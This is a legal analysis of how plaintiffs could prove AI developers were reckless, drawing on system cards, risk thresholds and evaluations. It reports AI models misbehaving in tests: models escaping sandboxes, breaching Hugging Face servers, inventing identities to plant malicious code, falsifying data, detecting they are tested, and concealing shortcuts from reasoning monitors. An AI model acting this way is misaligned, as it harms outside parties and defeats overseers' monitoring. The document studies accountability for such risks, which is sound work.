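# Proving that AI developers knew the risk: system cards, evaluations, internal documents and executive statements

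## What recklessness requires and what counts as awareness

Recklessness is a state of mind that the law treats as worse than carelessness but less bad than intent. A reckless person is aware of a serious and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. In the United States, that awareness often determines whether a defendant who caused an accident only has to compensate the victim or can also be convicted of a crime or ordered to pay punitive damages, which civil courts impose as punishment. The prosecutor or plaintiff therefore has to prove what the defendant knew before the harm occurred.

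Companies that build advanced AI systems write a good deal about the risks. A developer usually publishes a system card with a major new model. The card reports how the company tested the model, which safeguards it added and what risks remain. These tests, called evaluations, measure what the model can do, such as finding flaws in software, or what it tends to do, such as deceiving its users. Testing includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Some company heads have also warned in public that AI could end in disaster. If somebody sues, the emails and drafts behind these documents and statements can come out in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

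Suppose a model helps a stranger shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. The developer had published test results showing that the model was good at breaking into networks, and its chief executive had told an interviewer that AI might kill a great many people. This is good evidence that people at the company thought AI was dangerous, but it usually isn't enough to prove recklessness. A court will also want to know whether they understood that releasing this model, with these safeguards, created a substantial risk of this kind of harm, and whether they did enough about it.

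Authorities have taken up versions of this question. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes a criminal investigation by Florida's attorney general into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a civil suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which the state announced on June 1, 2026. The disputes the paper surveys stem from claims that a chatbot gave information or guidance before a suicide, a mass shooting at a university and a double murder. Rinkerman, writing within days of the state's suit, takes no position on whether these allegations are true.

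### Negligence, recklessness and knowledge

Many American definitions of these terms come from the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 for legislatures to copy. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, so the Code binds no one until a state enacts it. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability. The central one is section 2.02.

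Take the owner of a haulage firm, one of whose trucks has failing brakes. The truck runs away on a hill and kills someone.

The owner has skipped two years of inspections, and it has never crossed his mind that the brakes might fail. Under section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, as reproduced by UMKC School of Law, he is negligent if he "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and is not. His failure to notice the risk must be a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take, so negligence under the Code is considerably more serious than the ordinary carelessness for which people pay compensation in civil court.

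He is reckless if he "consciously disregards" a risk of that same description. On Monday a mechanic tells him that the brakes could fail on a steep descent. He understands her, but on Tuesday he sends the truck over the hills because a customer is waiting. He is reckless even if he sincerely hopes that nothing will happen, because recklessness does not require wanting the harm.

The standard for knowledge is much higher. A person knowingly causes a result when "he is aware that it is practically certain that his conduct will cause" it. The owner would meet this standard if he had seen for himself that the brakes did not work at all and still ordered the driver down the mountain.

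The Code uses the same words, "substantial and unjustifiable risk", for negligence and recklessness. The conversation with the mechanic makes the owner reckless rather than negligent. Likewise, evidence that an AI developer was aware of the risk turns a case about poor testing into a case about recklessness. Knowledge in the Code's sense will rarely be at issue, since hardly anyone releases a product while practically certain that it will kill. The Code also makes recklessness the default, so a prosecutor must prove at least recklessness where a criminal statute names no state of mind. Some states have made the mental element still plainer. In Oregon, a reckless person "is aware of and consciously disregards" the risk, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Definitions Intentional Knowing Reckless* (2025).

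Recklessness separately requires that the risk be unjustifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* repeats the Code reporter's explanation that a person with a proper purpose can create even a substantial risk without being reckless, as when a surgeon performs a dangerous operation. If the haulier sends his faulty truck to carry families out of a rising flood, few juries would call him reckless, even though he runs the same risk with the same awareness. An AI developer could make a similar argument based on the medical or scientific uses of its model. The strength of that argument will depend on whether those benefits required the particular risk, or whether the company could have had them with another month of testing or a tighter safeguard.

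### Known risks and obvious risks

Suppose no mechanic had spoken to the owner, but a brake warning light had been on all week. The owner swears he never thought about it, and the jury believes him. Whether he was reckless depends on the jurisdiction and the type of case. A subjective test requires that he actually perceived the risk, while an objective test requires only that the risk was so obvious that he should have.

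The leading American case on the difference is *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a transgender prisoner, alleged that federal officials had placed her in the general population of a violent penitentiary, where another inmate beat and raped her within two weeks. The officials were liable under the Constitution only if they had shown "deliberate indifference". Lower courts equated this with recklessness, but they disagreed about which kind. The U.S. Supreme Court chose the subjective kind, which it took from criminal law. An official must know facts that point to a serious danger to prisoners, and "must also draw the inference" that the danger is real. The Court said that an official who should have seen the danger and did not may deserve criticism, but has not inflicted a punishment.

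In 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court noted that civil law is generally more generous to the injured than criminal law. It applied the civil version of recklessness in *Safeco Insurance Company of America v. Burr* (2007), a dispute over whether insurers had recklessly broken a federal law on credit reports. The Court explained that civil recklessness means running an unjustifiably high risk that is "either known or so obvious that it should be known". It quoted the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American civil law by the institute that drafted the Model Penal Code. Under section 500 of the Restatement, a person is reckless who acts "knowing or having reason to know" of facts that would lead a reasonable person to see the danger, if that danger is substantially greater than in ordinary negligence. A footnote in *Safeco* adds that criminal recklessness also requires subjective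 knowledge. The federal appeals court in Chicago made the same distinction in *Slade v. Board of School Directors*, saying that a criminal defendant must have known of the serious risk, whereas at common law it is enough that the risk was obvious.

These two tests require different proof from a claimant suing an AI developer. Evaluation results are facts from which someone could infer a danger. An executive's warning is some evidence that a person at the company had drawn that inference. Under *Farmer* the claimant needs both, and they must concern the same danger. Under the Restatement the claimant can instead prove that the company had the results and that a reasonable person would have inferred the danger from them, whatever the executives thought. The objective test can also work against the claimant. In *Safeco* the justices called a high risk of harm, "objectively assessed", the essence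 of common-law recklessness. On that view, a chief executive's fears do not make a release reckless if the risk was actually small.

The division between criminal and civil law is less neat than these opinions suggest. In civil suits over elder abuse, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained* (2025) has jurors decide whether the defendant "knew it was highly probable" that the conduct would cause harm, a demanding subjective test. By contrast, in *Ford Motor Co. v. Cosper*, a product-liability case, Georgia's highest court read a statutory phrase about "reckless" disregard for life to cover a manufacturer with reason to know of the dangerous facts. *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, attributes some of the confusion to the Restatement and concludes that courts have never interpreted its key elements consistently.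 In England, the House of Lords adopted a subjective test for criminal damage in *R v G* (2003), which requires that the defendant was aware of the risk and that taking it was unreasonable in the circumstances known to the defendant.

In another prison case, the full Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, refined the subjective test in 2024. It held that a defendant must have actually known that "his own acts or omissions" put the plaintiff at substantial risk. Knowing that there is a danger in the surroundings is not enough. If a court applied that reasoning to AI, a developer who had said that "AI" might cause a catastrophe could reply that the remark was about the technology, or about careless competitors, not its own product. However, the decision concerns the Eighth Amendment, and a state court hearing a manslaughter or product case does not have to follow it.

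### Where awareness matters, and how firmly a party must prove it

Two crimes come up most often in discussions of AI developers. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who recklessly puts others in danger of death or serious injury commits reckless endangerment, a minor offence, even if no one is hurt. A person who recklessly causes a death commits manslaughter. Both definitions vary by state, and Florida's manslaughter statute uses the older phrase "culpable negligence". *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practitioners from the website Just Security, notes that Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and three people died, but the jury acquitted the company.

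Civil law uses both "recklessness" and "gross negligence", which means an extreme lack of care. In *Farmer*, the U.S. Supreme Court called gross negligence a "nebulous" term and thought that in practice it usually meant much the same as civil recklessness. Awareness matters most in civil cases when the plaintiff seeks punitive damages. Section 3294 of the California Civil Code allows them for "oppression, fraud, or malice", and malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". Even after the plaintiff has proved awareness, the defence can still argue that the conduct was not despicable.

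Florida's equivalent, section 768.72 (Florida Senate, *Pleading in civil actions; claim for punitive damages*, 2024), allows punitive damages for either intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Intentional misconduct means the defendant actually knew that the conduct was wrong and that injury was highly probable. Gross negligence means the conduct was so reckless or careless that it amounted to "a conscious disregard or indifference" to the life, safety or rights of the people exposed to it. A plaintiff could argue that indifference requires less awareness than disregard does.

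| Claim | State of mind to prove | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless endangerment or manslaughter, on the Model Penal Code pattern | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Civil recklessness, for compensation | A known risk or, in many courts, an obvious one | More likely than not |
| Punitive damages in California | Willful and conscious disregard, with despicable conduct (or intent, oppression or fraud) | Clear and convincing evidence |
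| Punitive damages in Florida | Gross negligence in the sense of conscious disregard or indifference (or intentional misconduct) | Clear and convincing evidence |

"Clear and convincing" lies between the other two standards, and judges commonly explain it to jurors as proof that makes a fact highly probable. Under *Fla. Stat. § 768.725*, a plaintiff in Florida must meet this standard to show entitlement to punitive damages, but needs only the greater weight of the evidence to prove the amount.

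The standard of proof is distinct from the size of the risk. A jury can be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that an executive believed there was a five per cent chance of disaster. Whether a five per cent chance is substantial is a separate question.

Florida's rule on when a plaintiff may claim punitive damages also makes public documents unusually valuable. Under section 768.72, a plaintiff must first point to evidence that would reasonably support the claim. At that early stage, the plaintiff may have little more than what the company has published and what its executives have said publicly. The same section directs courts to allow discovery on punitive damages liberally, so a system card that suggests awareness may help the plaintiff obtain the internal messages that prove it.

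### Working out what someone knew

Defendants seldom admit that they noticed a risk and ignored it, so juries nearly always infer awareness from circumstances, such as what the defendant read, who had warned him, and what he did next. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of proof in *Farmer*. A claimant could show that the danger was "longstanding, pervasive, well-documented, or expressly noted by prison officials in the past", and that the official had been exposed to the information and must have known. Jurors may also infer awareness from the obviousness of a risk, but they are not required to, and the official can still show that he was unaware of it.

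The lower court had thrown out Farmer's case because she never told the officials that she was afraid. The justices sent it back because she could use any relevant evidence to show that the officials were aware of the risk. They pointed to a remark that one of the defendants had made earlier, as warden of a different penitentiary, that there was a high probability Farmer could not safely function there. This may matter for an AI case, because the remark helped keep open the question of what the officials knew even though it was about another prison. But the warden was speaking about Farmer in particular and about a very similar place, while an executive's forecast about AI in general is much less closely connected to the harm.

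*People v. Knoller*, a California murder case that Just Security discusses, shows how such evidence accumulates. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large, aggressive dogs, which killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. People had warned her that the dogs had killed livestock, and had advised her to muzzle and train them. In around 30 incidents, the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. Although no document recorded her thoughts, the jury inferred that she was aware of the risk from the warnings, the incidents and her decision to keep walking the dogs unmuzzled.

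The evidence against an AI developer is more varied than that, and most of it bears on only part of what a claimant must prove. Four questions help to sort it:

1. Which risk was known?
2. How large did people believe it to be?
3. Who knew it, and when?
4. Did they go ahead without an adequate response?

How the risk is described can decide a case. In *Knoller*, the trial judge required the defendant to have known of a high probability of death, the Court of Appeal required only awareness of a risk of serious bodily injury, and the California Supreme Court required awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life. A defendant need not foresee the exact event. Prison officials who know that assaults are common cannot escape liability by saying they did not know who would attack whom, and by the same reasoning a developer need not have predicted the particular hacker or hospital.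 But a general belief that "AI could be catastrophic" probably does not count as awareness of a danger from one model's hacking skills. Much of the argument in an AI case will be about how closely the known risk has to match the harm.

A subjective test for recklessness protects people who honestly underestimate a risk, so a defendant's belief about its size matters. Under *Farmer*, a prison official who knew all the underlying facts but believed, "albeit unsoundly", that the risk was insubstantial is not liable. Under a subjective test, a developer whose staff sincerely attributed an alarming evaluation result to a flaw in the evaluation could make the same argument. An executive who has published a high estimate of the danger will find that argument harder to make. Courts have not set a numerical probability at which a risk becomes substantial.

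Because a company has no mind of its own, courts need rules for deciding when an employee's awareness counts as the company's. For punitive damages in California, the conscious disregard must generally be that of an officer, director or managing agent. Timing matters too. A warning that arrives after the harm doesn't show that the developer knew of the risk beforehand. But a developer that serves its model over the internet can restrict or withdraw it at any time, so something it learns a month after release can count as awareness for harm that occurs in the second month. Refusing to confirm what one strongly suspects can also count as knowing.

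A defendant who knew of a grave risk can still avoid liability by responding to it reasonably. Under *Farmer*, officials who do so are not liable even if the harm happens anyway. By contrast, the Judicial Council of California cites an elder care decision holding that jurors could find recklessness in a facility's practice of knowingly breaking staffing rules to cut costs. A system card's list of a model's dangerous abilities helps to prove that the company knew of them, but its description of safeguards can help the company's defence if the safeguards were in place and the company had good reason to think they would work.

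## System cards, evaluations and the company's own risk thresholds

A system card is the easiest evidence for a plaintiff to get, because anyone can read it online. Florida's suit against OpenAI already quotes the company's report on an older model, GPT-4. Under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it. Rule 106 lets the company insist that the jury also hear any other part of the document that fairness requires. Both sides will probably quote the same card, since it usually contains plenty of material that helps each of them.

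### What a system card contains

Most system cards contain five kinds of statement. The examples below come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which OpenAI published when it released the model on September 3, 2026.

| Kind of statement | Example from the Astra card | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Astra built a working attack on the official release of a web browser | Which risk the company knew about |
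| What the model tends to do | Astra looked for a way round a warning or barrier in 19 per cent of test runs | Which risk, and roughly how large |
| How well the safeguards work | With its outer safeguards off, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of hostile hacking prompts | How large the risk was, and whether the response was adequate |
| What risk remains | OpenAI's monitor may miss misbehaviour | How large the company believed the risk to be after its response |
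| Why the company released the model | OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient | Who knew, and whether they responded |

Statements about capability are the best evidence of which risk the company knew about. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, without hints. After 29 hours the model had a working attack, though on a build that turned out to lack some of the real product's defences. The experts then asked for a version that worked on the official release, and Astra produced one in another 12 hours. In Astra's system card, OpenAI also listed the disasters it wanted its safeguards to prevent, including disruption of industrial control systems "or other critical infrastructure". If someone used Astra to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients' families could cite the company's description of something very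 similar, in a document about this model, and would not have to rely on the chief executive's remarks about AI in general.

However, a model that can write an attack will not necessarily do so for every user. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program showing that attackers could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted security workers, it completed 92 per cent. OpenAI's lawyers would cite the lower figure to the jury. If the attacker had stolen a vetted worker's account, the plaintiff would cite the higher one and point out that OpenAI had named "compromised trusted identities" as a threat.

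A model's tendencies matter most when it does harm that nobody asked for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. It misbehaved like this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A plaintiff would cite these results, and the defence would respond with OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, in which the monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra, against 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

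OpenAI reports that four outside firms tried to jailbreak the system, meaning to trick it into giving forbidden help, and that none found a weakness that met the company's criteria for severity. One part of the automated testing took an estimated 200,000 hours of chip time. This testing is good evidence that OpenAI took a known danger seriously. But OpenAI also concedes that its monitor may miss some misbehaviour and that "harmful actions can occur before it intervenes". The monitor does not cover one of the interfaces that programmers use, where, OpenAI explains, the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the monitor cannot automatically pause the conversation. If the harm came through one of these gaps, the plaintiff could show that OpenAI already knew about the gap.

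The reasons for release are often the weakest part of a card. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning had. It released the model anyway, saying that the alignment results "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". Alignment here means how far a model behaves as its developer intends, and the results showed that Astra respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A plaintiff would point out that Sol had performed poorly. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems that included a forbidden shortcut. With its usual safeguards off, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4 per cent of the time. Astra never did, which is a real improvement, but a model can be safer than Sol and still pose a substantial risk.

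OpenAI describes the safeguards part of the card as a summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which its leadership relied on to decide that the protections were sufficient. This helps a plaintiff because it ties knowledge of the risk to senior people rather than to a junior tester. The defence would cite the same decision as proof that those people honestly thought the model was safe enough to release.

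Developers also revise system cards after publication. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A plaintiff suing over a harm on September 5 would need the original version, or internal drafts showing that staff had already made the point.

### Why thresholds matter

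Few jurors could say whether a test result is alarming. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor. The increase is large, but the figures alone don't show whether Astra is dangerous. A safety framework gives jurors a standard for judging them, because the company decides in advance which abilities it would consider too dangerous to handle without extra protection. When a model reaches that level, the plaintiff no longer needs an expert witness to explain why the result was cause for concern.

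OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI left an unusually clear record of when it came to believe that Astra was this dangerous. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". In a later update, OpenAI promised to limit access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities and to be open about the remaining risks. On September 3, the day of the release, its *Safety overview* (2026)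 confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical. OpenAI therefore had nearly four weeks between recognising a possible Critical rating and releasing the model, a period that lawyers in most recklessness cases have to reconstruct from emails and calendars.

Given those dates, OpenAI could hardly deny that it knew Astra was good at hacking, so a trial would mostly be about how the company responded. The framework required safeguards even for Astra's use inside the company. According to the system card, OpenAI encrypted the model's files, restricted access to them, monitored the model's use of tools, and paused any work that did not comply until staff had fixed it. A plaintiff would call the pause an admission that some work had gone on without the safeguards, while the company would call it proof that it enforced its rules. Which reading is fairer depends on how long that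 work had run and who knew about it, and the card does not give enough detail to judge.

The defence might also argue that a rating can overstate what the company believed, because careful people choose the higher rating when unsure. This argument is fairly strong for biology, where OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution and noted that laboratory studies might change its conclusion. It is weaker for hacking, because OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold, which goes beyond taking a precaution. OpenAI wrote this despite having some grounds for a lower rating, since Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges.

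A developer can reach a risk threshold without violating its framework. OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and the company says it had them. A plaintiff would have a much stronger case if a developer had reached its threshold and then skipped the safeguards its own policy required. If the haulage owner had a written rule that no truck leaves the yard with its brake warning light on, and he sent one out anyway, he couldn't easily claim that he never thought of the danger, because he had written a rule about it.

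Even so, a developer that breaks its own rule isn't automatically reckless. The rule may be stricter than a reasonable company would need, or the breach may be trivial, such as a form filed a day late. The plaintiff still has to show that the breach left a substantial risk in place and that someone understood this. If courts treated every breach as recklessness, developers could best protect themselves by writing vague policies.

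Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revision is sensible when the science is moving this fast, but a jury would want to know whether the company changed a threshold before or after it saw that a model was about to cross it.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

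Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up the development of better AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarised the version that took effect in July. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it sees its models' abilities improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause. It can therefore reach the threshold on a forecast alone.

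In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with a private version of the same report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

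The outsiders who read the private version work at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. They calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". METR also agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

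The published sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's doubt. A plaintiff would say that Anthropic told the public one thing while believing another, which overstates the difference. The doubt is still important for recklessness, because a person who thinks he may already have crossed a line is aware of that possibility. The private version would therefore be better evidence of awareness than the public one. The defence would answer that a company trying to hide its doubts would have been unlikely to share them with an outside evaluator.

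METR had already examined this part of Anthropic's risk assessment before August. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the same section in Anthropic's February risk report, and it expected the company to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated. A plaintiff would compare the versions to see what the company had learned in between, while any corrections would count in Anthropic's favour.

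In the first week of November, as Cotra noted, Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Cotra, whose colleagues at METR had done the assessment, took it to show that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

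It probably matters little for the law of recklessness that Anthropic only expected the acceleration. A risk is something that may happen, and the haulage owner was reckless although he had never seen the brakes fail. A company that records its expectation has come close to recording awareness. Faster research is a reason to think that future models will be more dangerous and that tests will go out of date sooner, but it is several steps removed from any particular injury, which makes a plaintiff's case harder. Someone hurt by a Claude model in 2027 could use the declaration to show that Anthropic knew its safety work had to speed up. They would need something much more specific, such as an evaluation of the model involved, to show that Anthropic knew of the danger that caused the injury.

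The finding that progress had doubled is also less exact than it sounds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) simplified this to say that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, so a lawyer who quoted the news story would invite a correction. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so it might not settle the matter even if a plaintiff obtained it in discovery.

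The weight of an outside review as evidence depends on what the reviewers could see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers a different part of the August report. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. A defendant who tells a jury that independent experts checked its work should expect questions about such terms.

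### Weak points in the inference

Test results can make a developer aware of a risk even when the test conditions differ from real use, which is the first objection a developer will raise. OpenAI ran many of its evaluations of Astra without the usual safeguards, chose difficult cases and warned that the results do not describe normal use. So 60 runs out of 499 should not be presented as the chance that Astra will attack a stranger, and estimating the number of injuries from a test rate takes much more information. But a test without safeguards still shows the company what risk remains if the safeguards fail. OpenAI also treated its capability test results as a lower bound, since better prompting or longer runs might reveal greater capability. A developer that dismisses its bad results as artificial will also have trouble relying on its good ones, which came from the same kind of test.

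Models may also notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research, a safety lab, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way. Test awareness can also help the defence. The UK institute's results are much less worrying if Astra attacked the outside projects only because it had correctly worked out that they were fake. The institute did not know whether this was so, but noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then gone beyond their limits.

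In August, Anthropic acknowledged the same weakness. A lawyer for the company could quote the heading "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" from its risk report, where misalignment means a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. The plaintiff would quote another heading, from the section on limitations, "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

A low rate can also mislead when it is measured from the model's written reasoning. When OpenAI investigated why Astra had become better at controlling that reasoning, it reported being fairly confident that it had not directly graded the reasoning to any significant extent. The worry is that a developer could accidentally penalise a model during training for writing about the shortcuts it takes. The model might then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them, and anyone who checked only the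 reasoning would see what looked like a large improvement.

If the developer in this example later defended a release by citing how rarely its models discussed misbehaviour, a plaintiff who had found emails about the penalty could show that staff knew how such a figure could mislead. The developer could fairly reply that the mistake concerned one training run and did not show that its later results were wrong. A plaintiff who proves only that staff knew a measurement might be unreliable has not proved that they knew the danger was large, and so has not proved conscious disregard of a substantial risk. The inference of conscious disregard is stronger if the developer had a better test available and chose not to run it, because that begins to look like wilful blindness.

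A result below the threshold is often the defendant's best evidence. OpenAI found that Astra did not reach its High level for AI self-improvement. Under a subjective test, sincere reliance on such a finding is not recklessness, even if the finding was wrong. The other side can respond by asking what else the company knew. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" looks like a confident finding on its own, but less so alongside the private version. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one model from the next. The company kept its rating at "low", though with less conviction. When tests stop distinguishing between models, a rating depends more on the judgement of the staff, and their messages to one another become more important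 evidence than the score.

The same commentary describes a failure at Anthropic that would be hard to call reckless, because the company had not noticed it. Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, had left a gap in its protection against known chemical and biological threats for eleven months. If someone had exploited the gap in that time, the victims could have argued that Anthropic was negligent because a careful developer would have found it. Once staff discovered the gap, they knew of the risk, and any delay in fixing it would have been much more serious.

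Finally, a developer can argue that reckless companies don't publish 186 pages about their own risks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, assuming it had not left out the worst. Publication shows that someone looked for problems, and it lets customers and outside researchers protect themselves. It does much less for a hospital patient, who has never read a system card and could not have acted on it. Disclosing a risk counts as a response only to the extent that it leads somebody to reduce the risk. The haulage owner would not have made his truck safer by posting the mechanic's warning on his website before sending the truck over the hills.

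## Incidents and warnings before the harm

Suppose the brakes on one of the haulage owner's trucks fail on the depot ramp in March, and the truck rolls through a fence without hurting anyone. In June a second truck with the same brakes runs away on a hill and kills someone. The March accident may be better evidence of the owner's awareness than any inspection report. A company chooses the conditions of a test and can later call them artificial, but this accident happened on an ordinary working day. Its date also establishes when the owner found out. He had to pay for the fence and decide whether the rest of the fleet could go out the next morning. If he sent the trucks out unchanged, a jury can infer a good deal from that decision.

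The decision can also help him if he replaced the brakes on every truck after the March accident and the June failure had a different cause, because it shows that he took a known danger seriously. Lawyers therefore argue about how closely the earlier event resembled the later one and what the company did in between.

### How similar the earlier incident must be

American courts generally admit evidence of an earlier incident only if it was substantially similar to the one in the case. That usually means the same product or part failed in a similar way under similar conditions. Without this rule, a plaintiff could list every accident a large company had ever had, and the jury might punish the company because there were so many.

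Courts apply the rule less strictly when the plaintiff offers the incident only to show notice. If the plaintiff wants to prove that the brakes were defective, one failure is evidence about another only if both had the same cause. Notice depends on whether news of the first failure would have alerted a person to the danger, which is possible even if the causes differ. A federal appeals court relaxed the requirement for notice in *Jackson v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1986), a case about a truck wheel that came apart explosively. California's highest court had taken a similar view in *Laird v. T. W. Mather, Inc.* (1958), where it was enough that the earlier accident would have drawn the defendant's attention to the danger. So the March accident counts as notice even if a leaking hose caused it and worn pads caused the one in June. A burst tyre in March would not count, because it would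 not have alerted the owner to a problem with his brakes.

The looser rule only makes the incident admissible. Under a subjective test of recklessness, jurors must still decide whether the defendant saw the connection between the two events, and the less alike the events were, the more easily the defendant can deny seeing it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test had 898 very hard problems, and the models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. They ran as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they got onto it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people to use. They were mostly looking for answers to the test, as OpenAI's *The Hugging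 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. An unreleased research model did most of this, and no person had told the agents to attack anyone.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

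What people at OpenAI had noticed before the harm matters most in a recklessness case. OpenAI's account, published on August 26, gives an unusually full timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the board existed |
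| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Staff opened a security incident after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service | Staff fixed some weaknesses, rebuilt the service and resumed the hacking evaluations |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the test runs, and went public on July 21 |

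The attack on Hugging Face, which began about July 10, falls between the third and fourth rows. The event in the calendar closest to conscious disregard came on June 27, when on-call staff investigated a warning, found that agents were doing something they should not have been able to do, and let the evaluation continue. A plaintiff would compare them to the haulage owner after his talk with the mechanic. But the activity they traced was inside OpenAI's own network, so they may have seen it as a nuisance to the company's engineers and never imagined an attack on an outsider. That would protect them under a subjective test. The messages they exchanged that day would probably settle whether they foresaw such an attack.

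OpenAI wrote in its technical report, which Axios quotes, that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". A plaintiff's lawyer would certainly show the court the second version, because it comes close to admitting carelessness. It isn't an admission that anyone understood the danger at the time, so it would help a plaintiff most in a civil court where proving that the risk was obvious is enough.

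OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that the monitoring system it was using in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff had already used what they learned from the attack to make that system better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the June version might have done worse. A plaintiff would also need to show that somebody chose to leave these tests unmonitored while aware of what could go wrong.

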